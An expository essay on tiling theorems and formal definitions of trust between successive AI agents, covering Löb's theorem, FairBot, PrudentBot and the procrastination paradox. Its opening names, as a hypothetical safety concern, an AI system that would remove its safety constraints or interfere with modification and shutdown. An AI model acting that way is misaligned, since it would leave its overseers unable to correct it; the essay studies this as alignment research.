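Demski and colleagues hope to use tiling theorems for four pairings of trustor and trustee. When both are stages of an AI system, the theorems would show whether its safety properties will last. *Seeking Collaborators* argues that if a system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its designers are effectively fighting it. Between agents in general, tiling is a condition of rationality. When a human is the trustor and an AI system the trustee, the theorems concern whether people who build a system to a given design would have reason to wish they had built it differently. When the AI system is the trustor, the theorems concern *corrigibility*, which requires, among other things, that the system not want to interfere when people modify it or shut it down. Demski and colleagues say the theorems are still far from giving practical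 advice on any of these.

Very few people work on tiling, and when Demski wrote *Seeking Collaborators*, he knew of nobody else from the earlier research who was still working on it. His follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the separate class of self-modifying actions that always work and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. When he published *Coherent Care* in February 2026, he was preparing another tiling theorem and still defending UDT against decision theories that simply update.

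Demski has described his research on two undated pages for MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. On one, he asks for familiarity with UDT and starts with the simpler case of an agent that trusts itself. On the other, which seems to be later, he gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and models trust between agents that do update. He uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent the progress of AI, and asks when one should trust the other. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors doesn't cover two different inductors.

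## Which agent designs count as trustworthy under each definition?

An updateless agent may have no reason to change its later self, while a naive logical agent can't leave even its own copy in charge of a dam. The table shows whether an agent A of each design would trust its successor, B, under five definitions of trust.

- *Provable soundness*: A can prove that whatever B proves is true.
- *Accepting shown proofs*: A acts on B's proofs once it has checked them.
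- *Willing reliance*: A freely leaves B a task whose failure would be costly.
- *No wish to modify*: A would keep B as it is, even if changes were free.
- *Total Trust*: if A learns that B's estimate of any quantity is at least t, A's own estimate is at least t.

B is an exact copy of A, except in the descending chain, where B reasons in the next system down. The last three designs are new. An inconsistent logical agent can prove every sentence, a built-in truster relies on its copies without believing anything about them, and FairBot plays a game against another copy of FairBot. "n/a" means the definition doesn't apply.

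| Design | Provable soundness | Accepting shown proofs | Willing reliance | No wish to modify | Total Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive logical agent | No | Yes | No | No, if it can prove that a replacement works | n/a |
| Descending chain | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the chain ends | Yes, until the chain ends | n/a |
| Rogers's agent, which accepts only L-proofs | Only by a proof it won't act on | Yes | No | No, if it can prove that a replacement works | n/a |
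| Polymorphic agent | Only in a weakened form | Yes | Yes | Yes | n/a |
| Causal decision maker | n/a | n/a | Usually | Not in Newcomb's problem | Yes, if it expects to update correctly |
| Updateless decision maker | n/a | n/a | Usually | Yes, under the theorems' assumptions | No result known |
| Modest expert | n/a | n/a | Yes, if it totally trusts itself | No, if it could learn its own opinions | Yes, if it passes the averaging test |
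| Inconsistent logical agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | It proves both answers | n/a |
| Built-in truster | No | Depends on its other rules | Yes | Yes, having no view of its copy | n/a |
| FairBot | No | Yes | Yes | n/a | n/a |

### Where the definitions disagree

Accepting proofs it is shown is the easiest test for a logical agent to pass. An agent that failed would reject a valid proof in its own system after checking every line, so it couldn't act on its own reasoning either. The naive logical agent passes, but it still won't rely on its copy. Rogers's agent won't either. Its larger system L′ includes the axiom that L is sound, so it can prove in L′ that whatever its copy proves in L is true. But that proof isn't in L, and the agent acts only on proofs in L.

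Both agents would also swap their copy for the clockwork timetable if they had a proof that the timetable would keep the town dry. The polymorphic agent has no such reason to swap, because it has a proof about its copy that satisfies its own, weaker rule for acting.

A causal decision maker can willingly rely on its later self and still want to change it. Suppose it can pay $500 to play Newcomb's game, before the prediction is made. It expects its later self to take both boxes and find $1,000, for a profit of $500. Refusing would earn it nothing, so it pays. But if it could make its later self take only the closed box, the profit would be $999,500.

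The modest expert, forecaster B, disagrees with itself in a similar way. It gives a probability of 0.8 to whichever kind of night is coming, but isn't sure what its own probabilities are. Suppose B can bet on wet or dry, winning 1 if it is right and losing 5 if it is wrong. B values either bet at no more than 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so it declines. As Total Trust requires, B would rather act on its own opinions than fix a bet in advance. But B would accept a screen showing its own probabilities, because it could then work out what kind of night was coming and win 1 every time. Total Trust compares B's judgment with a fixed choice, so B can meet the definition and still want a better judge.

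The causal decision maker's entry under Total Trust depends on its beliefs, not its decision theory. An agent that is sure it will update correctly on what it learns and forget nothing satisfies Reflection towards its later self, and therefore Total Trust. The updateless agent is harder to classify because it doesn't act on its updated opinions in the ordinary way.

### An agent that proves everything

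An inconsistent logical agent can prove any statement, including that opening gate 3 will keep the town dry and that dynamiting the dam will, so its action depends on which proof it finds first. It can also prove its own soundness, and so passes the strictest test in the table. It approves its copy, but it would just as readily approve a stranger, a faulty clock or the program that refuses the chocolate.

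A designer could build this agent by accident while trying to help a naive one. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) start with an agent that has a safe default action and takes a different action only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. They then let the agent assume that whatever its successor proves is true. This lets the agent justify building a successor of the same kind, using the same argument its designers would use. But if the successor reasons in the same system, this assumption is the kind of axiom that Demski pointed out to Rogers, and it makes the system inconsistent.

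The possibility of inconsistency also causes trouble for consistent agents. A *Gödel machine*, a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites itself only when it has proved that rewriting is better than carrying on unchanged. Carrying on means using the same proof checker later, and the machine can't prove that this checker is consistent. Fallenstein and Soares point out that an inconsistent checker might approve any policy, including, by luck, the best one. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on.

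In that version, the Gödel machine never modifies its later self, because it can't prove that a change would help. It keeps running unchanged, so control passes to its later self by default, even though it can't prove that this later self is sound. This is closer to the position of the customers in Baier's poisoned shop than to willing reliance.

### An agent built to rely on its copies

We can avoid proofs by writing a rule into an agent's program that leaves the gates to B if B is an exact copy. This built-in truster needs no belief about what B will do. It passes the earlier test for willingness because it would still rely on B if declining had a value of 0. Every other program in the table also follows a rule, so rule-following is a weak objection to this one. A better objection is that it ignores the stakes, since it would rely on its copy whether L was 99 or 99 million.

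Game theorists have studied a similar agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two programs play once, and each can read the other's source code before choosing to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. *CliqueBot* cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots therefore cooperate, and no program can defect against a CliqueBot that cooperates, because a program with the same code makes the same choice.

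But CliqueBot, like the program in the chocolate game that accepts only its own code, can't recognize a harmless variation. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that even an added comment in the other agent's code would make CliqueBot defect.

The rule has a more serious fault in the dam example. If the built-in truster is a bad gatekeeper that opens every gate at noon, it will still leave control of the gates to a copy that does the same.

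### FairBot

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, look for a program that can decide which opponents to cooperate with. Their *FairBot* cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If Peano Arithmetic is sound, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

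Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This isn't obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and this circularity might seem to make both defect. Let X be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let Y be "the second cooperates with the first". As before, □ means "Peano Arithmetic proves".

1. From the two programs, Peano Arithmetic can prove □Y → X and □X → Y.
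2. It can also prove that if it proves "X and Y", it proves X and it proves Y. So it proves □(X and Y) → (□X and □Y).
3. By step 1, □X and □Y together imply X and Y. So Peano Arithmetic proves □(X and Y) → (X and Y).
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic therefore proves "X and Y". Both FairBots can find the proof they need, and both cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev found this result first. The third step is an instance of the soundness schema, but Peano Arithmetic can prove this instance from how the bots work, without assuming that its own proofs are true. Löb's theorem makes the FairBots cooperate, and it is also the theorem that keeps the naive logical agent at home.

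Neither FairBot has to prove that the other's system is sound, or even consider whether it is. Barasz and colleagues show this with two FairBots that use incompatible systems. One adds to Peano Arithmetic the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and the other adds the axiom that it isn't. They still cooperate, because plain Peano Arithmetic can carry out the whole argument and both systems contain it. If trust required belief in the other's reasoning, these two would be unlikely to trust each other.

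The result depends on what the bots try to prove. A more generous-looking program cooperates unless Peano Arithmetic proves that its opponent will *defect*. When two of these meet, both defect, by the same argument with "defects" in place of "cooperates". In both cases, each player faces a copy of itself with the same goal and proof system, but changing the rule for acting turns cooperation into defection.

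A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* therefore develops a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Under this version, two FairBots that search only for proofs up to a certain length cooperate if that limit is high enough. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since checked Löbian cooperation by machine.

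The pair is also stable because neither player can gain by submitting a different program, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) analyses as a *program equilibrium*. If my opponent submits FairBot and its proof system is sound, it cooperates only if I do. I can therefore get at most 2, which submitting FairBot already gives me.

FairBot's cooperation counts as willing reliance because it gives up a guaranteed payoff of 1 and would get 0 if its opponent defected. But this reliance is narrow, closer to relying on the clock than to leaving a copy in charge of the gates. FairBot only needs to prove that its opponent will cooperate on a single move. At the dam, A needs to know that B will choose well in situations A hasn't considered, and a proof that B will cooperate with A doesn't establish which gates B should open.

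### Predicting when the other agent will refuse

FairBot also cooperates with *CooperateBot*, which cooperates with everyone, so it gets a payoff of 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose *PrudentBot*, which cooperates only if its opponent passes two tests. Peano Arithmetic must prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and a slightly stronger system must prove that the opponent defects against *DefectBot*, which always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, which passes both tests, but defects against CooperateBot, which fails the second.

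The stronger system is Peano Arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot needs it to predict that FairBot will defect against DefectBot. FairBot would cooperate if Peano Arithmetic proved the falsehood that DefectBot cooperates, and, as in the dynamite example, Peano Arithmetic can't prove that it has no such proof. So PrudentBot has to assume that its opponent's system is consistent. FairBot doesn't need this assumption because it only has to prove that its opponent will cooperate.

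### The procrastination paradox

In all these games, something happens as soon as the programs choose. A line of successors, by contrast, can keep leaving a task to the next one. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent that wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or do nothing, in which case an identical agent faces the same choice the next day. If the agent trusts its successor's proofs, it can reason as follows:

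1. Suppose I don't press the button today.
2. Tomorrow's agent will either press it or have a proof that someone will press it later.
3. If tomorrow's agent has such a proof, what it proves is true.
4. Either way, someone will press the button, so I needn't press it today.

Every later agent can use the same argument, and each willingly relies on the next, so none ever presses the button even though they all care about getting it pressed. This is the *procrastination paradox*.

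In step 3, the agent assumes that its successor's proofs are true. An agent that reasons in standard set theory can't prove this about a successor using the same system, so it can't use this argument to justify waiting, and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way standard set theory solves the paradox. Anyone who removes the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

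The paradox can arise even when the agents are consistent. Suppose each day's agent has a different system, and each system proves that the next is sound. If the sequence goes on forever, all the systems can be consistent. But Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that such systems have only *nonstandard models*, which means their axioms can be true only if there are extra "whole numbers" like those that caused problems for the self-describing probability functions. The agents can then prove that someone presses the button on some day, even though nobody presses it on any ordinary day.

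The finite descending chain avoids this. Its last agent can't approve a successor that acts on unseen proofs, so it has to press the button itself. Each earlier agent can safely leave the task to the next one, and its trust is justified because the chain ends.

The endless chain of sound systems, which Fallenstein describes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, doesn't support the procrastinators' argument either. Its guarantee covers only claims that a single day could refute, such as "no day ever brings a flood", and not "someone will press the button one day", which always leaves open that someone will press it later.

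Using probabilities doesn't by itself remove the paradox. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers causal decision makers that consult a *reflective oracle*, an idealized device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each agent must press the button if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1. Otherwise it may choose whether to press.

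For every day, the oracle must give a probability of 1 to someone pressing the button on that day or later. If the probability for day 5 or later were below 1, the probability for day 6 or later would also be below 1. Day 5's agent would then have to press the button, which would make the probability for day 5 or later 1, a contradiction. The same argument applies to every other day. But when all these probabilities are 1, no particular agent has to press the button, and the oracle can consistently predict that no agent will.

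A commenter on that post finds the paradox hard to take seriously, because so many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems that will probably never arise. Another says the error is a missing base case, since each agent leaves the task to the next and the argument never shows that anyone performs it. Both comments seem right. A deadline solves the problem if the final agent presses the button when nobody else has. A preference for pressing it sooner also solves the problem. If pressing the button is worth 1 today, 0.9 tomorrow and 0.81 the day after, waiting is worth at most 0.9, so A should press it today however much it trusts its successor.

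The paradox is therefore a poor prediction about real machines, but still a good test of a definition of trust. If trust requires only that each agent be willing to rely on the next, an endless line of agents that each put off the task counts as trustworthy.

### Being trusted and deserving it

The naive logical agent has the opposite problem to the procrastinators. If its system is sound, its copy will never act on a false proof and so deserves to be trusted with the gates, but the agent refuses to trust it. The inconsistent agent trusts a copy that doesn't deserve it, and the built-in truster trusts its copy whether or not the copy deserves it.

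None of this shows that we should add reliability, or Rogers's proviso about soundness, to the definition of trust. But designers who want to use one of these definitions to certify that a successor is safe need a further condition, which depends on the definition they use.

Under the provable soundness definition, the trustor's own system must be sound. If A's system is sound and proves that B's system is sound, then B's system is sound and everything B proves is true. The inconsistent agent fails this condition, but the descending chain built on sound arithmetic meets it. The designers would still have to check that B acts on its proofs.

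If trust means accepting proofs that B shows, the system in which A checks them has to be sound, but B can be dishonest or reason badly. For example, a FairBot with an unsound system might use Peano Arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent, and play against an agent that cooperates if and only if Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. This FairBot can prove that its opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, the opponent defects, and FairBot gets 0. The same FairBot did well against another FairBot, so successful trust between two agents isn't good evidence that either can safely deal with strangers.

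The other three definitions need a condition on B itself. Under willing reliance, B's real chance of success has to be high enough for the task. If A puts that chance at 97 per cent but it is really 90, A will trust B with a task where L = 19, even though B falls short of the 95 per cent threshold. B would still be trustworthy for a task where L = 5, since the threshold is then about 83 per cent.

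Defining trust as having no wish to modify B needs the same condition, because of cases like the gatekeeper nobody can improve. Total Trust is a condition on A's opinions, which can be badly wrong. If A mistakes the anti-expert for the expert, A will totally trust it and let it choose every even bet, expecting to win 1 each time but losing 1 each time.

Whether B deserves trust can also depend on who is relying on it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot, so only FairBot is right to rely on it, although both do so in the same game with the same payoffs.
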